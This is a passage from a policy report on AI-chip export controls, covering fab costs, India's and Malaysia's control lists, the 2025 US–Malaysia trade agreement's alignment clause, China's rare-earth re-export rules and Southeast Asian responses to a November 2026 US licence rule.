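This is only a rough update. Part of the growth in sales came from higher prices for memory and accelerators, which don't require more factories, but fabs have also become more expensive. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2023 that a 2-nanometre fab processing 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, compared with about $20 billion for a 3-nanometre one. Nobody appears to have repeated the full 2021 exercise with current prices.

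China's experience suggests that the true cost is very high. Its three national chip funds had raised nearly 690 billion yuan (about $95 billion) by 2024, and local governments and companies spent much more. China still cannot make a lithography machine that competes with ASML's.

Small countries have a further problem, which is that one efficient fab makes far more than they can use. A wafer holds about 60 dies the size of an H100, so a fab with 50,000 wafers a month could print:

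50,000 × 12 × 60 = 36 million dies a year

Many of the fab's chips would be faulty. Even so, Malaysia's data centres, with about 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, could power only about 1.1 million H100s, so the fab would have to export almost everything it made. It would therefore depend on foreign customers as well as foreign suppliers.

### Partial capacity and new dependence

Few governments are trying to make everything themselves. A more modest argument is that some capacity is better than none, mainly because it gives a country time to respond if imports are cut off. A car factory that loses its chip supply may stop within weeks, as Honda's plant in Mexico did during the Nexperia dispute, whereas a fab that loses its equipment supplier can keep running for as long as its machines and spare parts last.

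A new fab can also give a country some influence over the fab's suppliers. Bhandari argues that ASML has much to gain from India because it faces restrictions in China, and because suppliers struggle to win orders from a fab that has already chosen its equipment. If ASML wants Indian orders for decades, it has a reason to argue against Dutch restrictions on India.

Critics reply that a fab makes a country more dependent on its suppliers. A country that only buys chips can switch sellers fairly easily, but once it has spent $11 billion on a fab, it needs parts and engineers from particular companies, and an embargo would leave the fab idle. *Semicon 2.0* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, points out that fabs still import much of their specialised machinery and gases. India is now subsidising companies that make some of these at home, but building up that production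 will take years.

The critics are more convincing about advanced fabs than about older ones. Rapidus has no alternative supplier if ASML stops selling to it. A 90-nanometre fab has more options, including a large second-hand market. ASML alone has refurbished and resold more than 600 machines, and Bhandari reports that 95% of the refurbished systems ASML sold over thirty years were still in use at the end of 2025. For India, and for Malaysia if it expands its existing fabs, capacity in older chips is reasonable insurance against shortages, but it would not help either country much in a dispute over NVIDIA's accelerators.

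### When a chip importer becomes an exporter

A country that begins to make chips that could fall under export controls also has to control its own exports. It needs control-list entries for those chips, engineers who can tell whether a product falls under them, and a way to check that a customer is not a front for someone else.

India has gone furthest with its list. On 23 October 2025, it brought into force a new Category 7 of SCOMET, its control list, which covers AI chips above a TPP threshold, along with advanced lithography, deposition and etching equipment (Majumder and Srivastava, *SCOMET Update*, 2025). India therefore no longer relies only on the Wassenaar measure of 64-bit speed, which misses the B300. *SCOMET Update* describes the new chip entry as covering integrated circuits, so an exporter of complete servers would have to check whether it also covers them.

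India controls advanced accelerators and lithography machines even though it makes neither, most likely because it wants to import them. Bhandari writes that India and the Netherlands would have to align their re-export rules before India could receive such sensitive equipment, and sees the new list as groundwork for that. India's limit for lithography tools is 45 nanometres, the same as the Dutch limit. India's domestic chip programme has therefore brought its controls closer to those of its partners.

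India also plans to build its own chip tools, and the India Semiconductor Mission's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Ecosystem* describes support for companies that make, assemble or refurbish chipmaking equipment. India was not among the 33 countries that the United States originally exempted from its December 2024 rule on foreign-made chip tools. An Indian company that made an advanced etching machine might therefore need an American licence to sell it to China, as a South Korean company might.

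In Malaysia, classification could become a problem before anyone there makes a large AI chip. The October 2026 products include a power controller for satellites, a flight controller for drones and a reprogrammable chip for industry and cars. Control lists based on Wassenaar's cover the most powerful reprogrammable chips and chips that can withstand very high doses of radiation. Missile-technology lists cover some flight controls for long-range drones. The Malaysian products may well fall below all of these limits, but someone has to check their specifications against the lists, and a design company with thirty engineers is unlikely to have anyone who knows how.

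Malaysia's AI chip directive would not fill the gap because of its weapons test. To control Malaysian accelerators reliably, MITI would have to add the thresholds to the Strategic Items List.

Most of the programmes leave export controls and customer checks to other laws. MITI's strategy has no measure on either. The India Semiconductor Mission's conditions for supporting a silicon fab include a minimum investment of 200 billion rupees, capacity for 40,000 wafers a month and a production-ready process that the applicant owns or licenses. None of the conditions concerns export controls, although SCOMET applies to the fab anyway. The EU also keeps its subsidies and export rules separate, and added semiconductor entries to its common control list in November 2025, according to Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025). Vietnam's 2025 decree gives officials a framework,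 but they would have to add AI thresholds to it.

Japan is better placed because METI both subsidises Rapidus and licenses exports, so the same ministry can deal with the company's customers from the start. Malaysia has a similar advantage, since MITI wrote the chip strategy and runs the permit system. MITI could require every company that receives a grant or an Arm token to classify its products and identify who owns its customers. Training 100 classification specialists would cost RM2 million at the strategy's estimate of RM20,000 per engineer. That is less than 0.01% of Malaysia's planned support for the industry.

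## Bargaining over alignment with US and Chinese controls

Malaysia benefits from controlling chips that Malaysian companies design, because foreign suppliers will trust those companies more. Requiring permits for American accelerators that pass through the country mainly serves US policy towards China. Malaysia does not share that policy, so its government, like others in the region, wants something in return.

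### Three possible policies

A government can copy the American controls into its own law, enforce only its existing laws while helping foreign investigators case by case, or decline to help at all.

| Policy | Expected gains | Expected costs | Nearest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match US controls | A claim to easier licensing; power to stop sales that are now legal at home | Lost Chinese business; Chinese retaliation; dependence on rules that Washington keeps changing | Japan and the Netherlands for chipmaking tools; India for AI chips |
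| Enforce national law and cooperate case by case | A neutral position; action against smugglers and fraudsters | The US may still treat the country as high-risk | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand |
| Decline | Chinese customers and goodwill; no new permits to administer | American import restrictions or tighter licensing | None openly; Indonesia and Brazil come closest in law, since their controls barely cover accelerators |

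Declining to align with US controls does not free a country's companies from US law. The Indonesian government, for example, decides only whether its own customs officers and courts help enforce those controls.

Copying the US controls doesn't remove the need for an American licence unless the United States grants an exemption in return. Without one, an exporter in Penang could need both a Malaysian and an American permit for the same server. The Netherlands got such an exemption for ASML's older lithography machines, but no Southeast Asian government has got one for accelerators.

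### What the US–Malaysia agreement would require

In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025). It would give Malaysia a lower American tariff in exchange for commitments that include export controls.

Article 5.1 attracted most of the criticism in Malaysia, but it concerns imports and doesn't cover the sale of accelerators to China. If the United States restricts imports from another country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure of "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable. An American ban on Chinese-made servers could therefore lead to a request for a Malaysian ban. The article also commits Malaysia to act against foreign-owned companies on its territory that export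 to the United States at below-market prices.

The first paragraph of Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to cooperate with the United States through the existing international export-control groups and to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not "backfill" those controls by supplying what American companies are forbidden to sell.

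The duty to align goes well beyond current Malaysian law. Malaysia would need a new legal basis to stop exports of accelerators that have no link to weapons of mass destruction, and to regulate sales between two companies in Malaysia.

The words "in force" are also ambiguous, since they could refer either to the controls that existed when the leaders signed or to whatever controls the United States has later. Malaysia would have to match the American data-centre control of November 2026 only on the second reading, under which it agreed in advance to rules it had not seen.

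The second paragraph of Article 5.2 is less strict, requiring Malaysia to cooperate, consistently with its own law, "with a view to restricting" its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List and two US Treasury sanctions lists. Huawei is on the Entity List, so such restrictions would work against Malaysia's hope of attracting the company as a customer for its chip industry. Under the third paragraph, Malaysia need only "explore" a system for reviewing foreign investments for security risks.

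In return, under the fourth paragraph, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls. The agreement thus obliges Malaysia to align without promising it any licences, and the United States can decide whether to reward alignment at all.

Other articles add to the imbalance. Under Article 5.3, Malaysia must fight transshipment that evades American duties, and the United States may end the agreement if Malaysia makes a new trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Article 7.4 lets either side impose new tariffs for economic or security reasons, but Malaysian tariffs can do far less harm to the American economy than American tariffs can do to Malaysia's.

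Both governments have described these commitments in softer language than the agreement uses. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate, subject to Malaysian law. The Office of the US Trade Representative's fact sheet, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, also refers to "cooperating on export controls". MITI is right that Malaysia would write its own rules, because the duty to align applies "through its domestic regulatory process". But that phrase governs how Malaysia aligns, and is hard to read as permission not to align.

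MITI also argued that Malaysia did not need to amend its laws to sign the agreement. That may be true, but Malaysia could hardly comply with the alignment clause under the current Strategic Trade Act.

### Signed but not in force

The agreement is not in force. Under Article 7.2, it takes effect 60 days after the two governments exchange written notices that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agree on. MITI confirmed to parliament in February 2026 that this exchange had not happened, according to Malay Mail (2026). The Star's *ART trade deal still under review* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had told parliament in January that he wanted to define "sovereignty and national interest" before ratifying the agreement.

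On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. Johari then declared the agreement "null and void", but *Malaysia, U.S.: Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, notes that neither side gave formal notice of termination. By July he was again speaking of ratification as a future event. Malaysiakini's *Forced labour* (2026) reports that he expected Malaysia to have two years after ratification to fill gaps in its laws on forced labour and excess industrial capacity.

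Both governments have good reasons not to abandon an unratified agreement. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed new duties on 14 economies for "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. The proposal relies on Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows duties in response to unfair trade practices and is also the basis for the forced labour tariffs that took effect in July. The table shows both sets of rates for the Southeast Asian countries studied here, using figures from Yusof, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (2026), Newsroom America, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), and Malaysiakini, *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026).

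| Country | Duty since July 2026 | Proposed ceiling | Alternative ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 10% | 18% | 25% if the US finds its commitments unsatisfactory |
| Indonesia | 10% | 18% | – |
| Thailand | 12.5% | 18% | – |
| Singapore | 12.5% | 20% | 10% with a trade agreement |
| Vietnam | 12.5% | 35% | 20% with a trade agreement |
| Philippines | 12.5% | Not among the 14 economies | – |

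The higher Malaysian ceiling depends partly on how well the United States thinks Malaysia is meeting its commitments under the October 2025 agreement. Those commitments include Article 5.2, so a dispute over chips could in principle lead to higher tariffs on rubber gloves and furniture. Malaysia exported RM198.65 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, of which RM56.2 billion were semiconductors, which come under a separate tariff law. If trade stayed the same and the duty applied to everything else, the difference between 18% and 25% would be:

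(198.65 − 56.2) × 0.07 ≈ RM10 billion a year

American importers would pay that sum to US customs, but many would press their Malaysian suppliers for lower prices or buy elsewhere.

Johari warned that tariffs could total 28% if the United States adds 18% to the existing 10%, according to The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). But Newsroom America reports that the proposals already account for existing Section 301 duties. If that means a combined ceiling of 18%, Malaysia's rate would be slightly lower than the 19% it negotiated in 2025. The US government plans to set the final rates in early 2027, so Malaysia is negotiating over chips and tariffs at the same time.

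### Pax Silica and the case of Singapore

Pax Silica is a US State Department initiative to build technology supply chains that depend less on China. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign.

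The declaration covers areas from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and AI models. Members say they will coordinate investment, respond to subsidised overproduction, and protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern", which in practice mainly means China. These are political commitments that no court can enforce. They do not require members to copy American export controls or the United States to license chips for members.

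Singapore is a good test of whether membership helps. It was among the first to sign, it has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2004, and its police were already prosecuting people over diverted servers. Eleven months after it signed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put it under the same licence requirement as Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, none of which was among the first signatories.

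Japan, South Korea and India also signed the declaration and did not receive a destination-based licence requirement. But they had none before they joined, and they are less suspected than Singapore of being major routes for smuggled chips. Their treatment probably reflects this, along with older alliances and BIS's view of their controls, more than the declaration.

In November 2025 the United States approved sales of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia. The approvals came a month before Pax Silica began and followed separate deals that involved large investments and security conditions. They are therefore evidence that bargaining company by company can secure chips, not that joining the initiative does.

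As of early December 2026, membership had not brought Singapore easier access to accelerators. It may still help in the current talks, since American diplomats now have a reason to show that joining was worthwhile. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, points out that the November rule creates tension with Washington's technology diplomacy in Southeast Asia.

### China's re-export rules

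China has built a system of export controls much like the American one. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that companies outside China would need Chinese licences to send certain goods containing Chinese rare earths between foreign countries. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, lasers and polishing materials, and China refines most of the world's supply.

The rule covered foreign-made goods in three ways, each of which has an American parallel.

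| Chinese rule of October 2025 | American parallel |
|---|---|
| Listed rare-earth materials from China that someone re-exports | US-origin goods |
| Listed foreign goods in which Chinese rare-earth materials make up at least 0.1% of the value | The *de minimis* test, usually above 25% |
| Listed foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology | The foreign direct product rule |

China's value limit was low. Suppose a factory in Penang makes a $2,000 motor assembly that counts as a listed product. Chinese rare earths worth $2 would bring it under Chinese law, whereas American law would normally apply only if it contained more than $500 of controlled US parts. A manufacturer could easily cross the Chinese limit without knowing it, because few companies can trace a gram of dysprosium back to a refinery.

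The ministry planned to refuse most licences for foreign military users. It would review applications case by case if the goods were for AI with possible military uses, or for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment to produce either. A Malaysian supplier of parts to ASML or TSMC could therefore have needed permission from Beijing.

China suspended the rare-earth rule in November 2025 as part of its trade truce with the United States, before most of the provisions on foreign-made goods took effect. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, and it is unclear whether China has renewed it. According to Newsroom America, the American tariff proposals of late November still used a rate from the October 2025 truce. This suggests the truce had survived in some form, though the suspension may still have lapsed.

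Companies would remain exposed even if the suspension were renewed. China's regulations on dual-use exports, in force since December 2024, authorise the ministry to control foreign-made goods with Chinese content, so it could restore the rule with a short announcement. China has also kept its April 2025 licence requirement for its own exports of seven rare earths. A 2021 law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against them. A Malaysian company with a factory in Shenzhen could face such a suit if it cut off a Chinese customer at the US government's request.

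Chinese officials have also warned governments directly. In April 2025, as countries began negotiating over Trump's tariffs, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against any that made a deal "at the expense of China's interests". In November 2025 it told Malaysia that it had "grave concerns" about the agreement Malaysia had signed with the United States the month before.

China has so far carried out such threats selectively. It restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants after the Dutch government intervened in the company. In January 2026 it banned dual-use exports to Japanese military users and warned that it would hold people in third countries liable for passing Chinese goods on to those users. The dispute with Japan was about its prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. Neither case is direct evidence of how China would respond if Malaysia added AI chips to its control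 list.

Malaysia would still be vulnerable to Chinese pressure. China is its largest trading partner, and roughly half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Beijing might not need to impose a formal penalty if Chinese cloud companies moved their next contracts to another country.

### The weeks after the November rule

The first economic damage in Malaysia came before BIS published the rule on 16 November. On 13 November, Teoh reported that bankers had paused about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres and expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. Investors were worried about companies linked to YTL Power's data-centre business, including Speedmatrix's parent, Megaspeed. YTL Power had lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, since the start of that week.

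The pause is therefore evidence of the harm uncertainty can do, but it can't be used to measure the effect of the final rule. Bankers were reacting to both the Megaspeed scandal and expected controls. The estimate also counts deals rather than their value, and comes from unnamed executives. But the industry is large enough for even a short pause to matter. Data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4% in 2021.

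One banker told Teoh that operators still saw more demand than they could supply, but that a data centre without processors has nothing to sell. The same banker thought that no one would lend to a company under American investigation, an effect that could last longer than six months. Lenders can refuse without proof of diversion, so a well-run operator could lose its financing because of one suspicious tenant.

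Malaysia first asked for clarification of the rule. On 18 November, two days after BIS announced it, Johari was seeking official details from the US embassy and trade representatives, particularly on licences and on data-centre services for third parties. He promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). He also said that operators who wanted American processors had to follow American regulations. Malaysia still refuses in principle to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but its minister was now relaying them to the affected companies.

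He went further a week later, when Malaysia told those operators not to deal with Megaspeed or its related companies after BIS listed them. This is close to what Article 5.2 of the trade agreement would require, but Malaysia did it without the tariff guarantee the agreement was supposed to provide.

Singapore asked for "trusted access". Within hours of the announcement, its ministries said they were exploring how to arrange this for Singaporean companies, Garekar reports. The phrase has no legal definition yet, but it would presumably give some local companies an exemption like the one for American cloud companies, in return for checks on who owns their customers.

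Singapore has a strong commercial argument for this. Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, noted that about 6,000 American companies operate there, according to AsiaOne. Many of them buy services from local firms that now have to wait for licences. But after the Aperia and Megaspeed cases, a promise of good conduct is unlikely to be enough. Singapore may have to offer evidence, such as a register of every large accelerator cluster in the country.

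Thailand was the most accommodating. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said, "We don't want to be a hub for transshipment", and promised closer scrutiny of companies, especially data centres (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Thailand was on the chip list even though it was close to a trade agreement with the United States. The day after BIS announced the rule, Trump and the Thai prime minister signed a joint statement in Manila on the bilateral agreement. The two governments had "substantially concluded" the talks but gave no tariff details or signing date (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and Thailand Say Reciprocal Trade Talks Are Substantially Complete*).

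Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect their operations and investment. It had already helped the United States earlier in 2026, when Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request as part of an effort to trace its NVIDIA chips. Ang reports that they found unused server racks with the processors missing, which suggests that nobody had installed the chips there.

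The raid strengthens the American argument for listing Indonesia, since missing processors are better evidence of risk than a large number of data centres. But it also shows that a country with no general law on dual-use exports can still help investigators. If the United States treats what a search finds mainly as proof of risk, other governments may be slower to conduct searches.

Brazil has different interests from the four Southeast Asian countries. The US excess-capacity proposals do not include it, so it cannot win a lower ceiling under them by cooperating on chip controls. In 2025 its government introduced tax breaks to attract data centres, but the new licence requirement makes these less attractive to Brazilian-owned operators than to their American rivals. Brazil also has some of the world's largest rare-earth reserves, which the United States wants to develop as an alternative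 to Chinese supply. It could reasonably ask for chip access when negotiating over mining investment, and none of the other four countries has as much to offer in rare earths.

### What Malaysia's permit requirement earned

The United States put Malaysia on its list despite the permit requirement of July 2025 and the seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport. BIS treated Malaysia the same as Indonesia, which has no comparable requirement.

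The best argument that Malaysia gained from the requirement is that it delayed the American controls. In early July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. MITI issued its directive about ten days later, and the Commerce Department did not publish the draft. Malaysian data centres could then import accelerators without an American licence for more than a year.

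Thailand was in the same draft and got the same delay without introducing an AI chip permit like Malaysia's. The United States was negotiating trade deals across the region and a truce with China at the time, and either could explain why it held back. Malaysia's directive may have helped, but the Thai case makes it hard to give the directive much credit.

Malaysia's tariff rate in July 2026 was 10%, against Thailand's 12.5%. As Yusof explains, the lower rate depended on promises about forced labour. Malaysia did not earn it through alignment on export controls.

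The directive's weak drafting gives BIS a partial defence. The United States could fairly object that a permit rule with a weapons test does not stop the sales it worries about, and that Malaysia did not know who was importing the chips. If so, Malaysia aligned only partly, rather than aligning fully and going unrewarded. But BIS has not published a standard that would have kept Malaysia off the list, so MITI cannot know how much more it needed to do.

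The directive may still have smaller benefits. BIS considers a country's export controls when it vets chip designers, and may do so when it reviews licence applications for data centres. Malaysian officials also gained a year's experience with a kind of cargo they had barely dealt with before.

### Secure supply or surrendered policy

Supporters of alignment point to the lack of alternatives. Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, the minister who negotiated the 2025 agreement, defended it in parliament as "the geopolitical reality we face", according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. US law applies to NVIDIA's accelerators wherever they go, and Chinese ones are scarce. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project based on Huawei's accelerators, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. BIS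 had warned the week before that using these chips anywhere could break US rules.

Critics answer that Malaysia would give up its freedom to choose its trading partners and still have to apply for every licence. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that even Zafrul admitted before leaving office that the arrangement was lopsided. American policy has also changed too often to be a safe basis for national law. A government that copied the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 would have been enforcing an abandoned rule by May. One that banned sales of the H200 to China as a matter of principle would have been embarrassed in January 2026, when the United States began considering such sales.

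The critics have the stronger case on the terms offered so far. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia each cooperated in a different way, and all four ended up on the same list. But none of them fully aligned with the American controls, and a government that did might do better. The treatment of Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking tools suggests this, since BIS exempted both by name from its December 2024 rule on foreign-made equipment.

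Those exemptions were valuable because they were written into the regulations, so companies could rely on them. A bank in Kuala Lumpur could not base a loan on a phrase such as "may take such cooperation into account". Regulations can change too, as when BIS withdrew the open-ended status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese factories after two years, but companies at least get notice of the change.

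Malaysia could therefore make its alignment conditional on a US exemption. The minister could prepare an order that adds AI accelerators to the Strategic Items List and requires a permit for every export, but bring it into force only when BIS publishes an exemption for Malaysian data centres that pass an agreed inspection. The order could lapse if BIS withdrew the exemption. China would probably still object, but Malaysia could point out that the permit requirement applied to every destination and did not name China. BIS is taking comments on its rule until 19 January 2027, shortly before the United States settles its tariff rates, so Malaysia has a few weeks to make this offer in writing.
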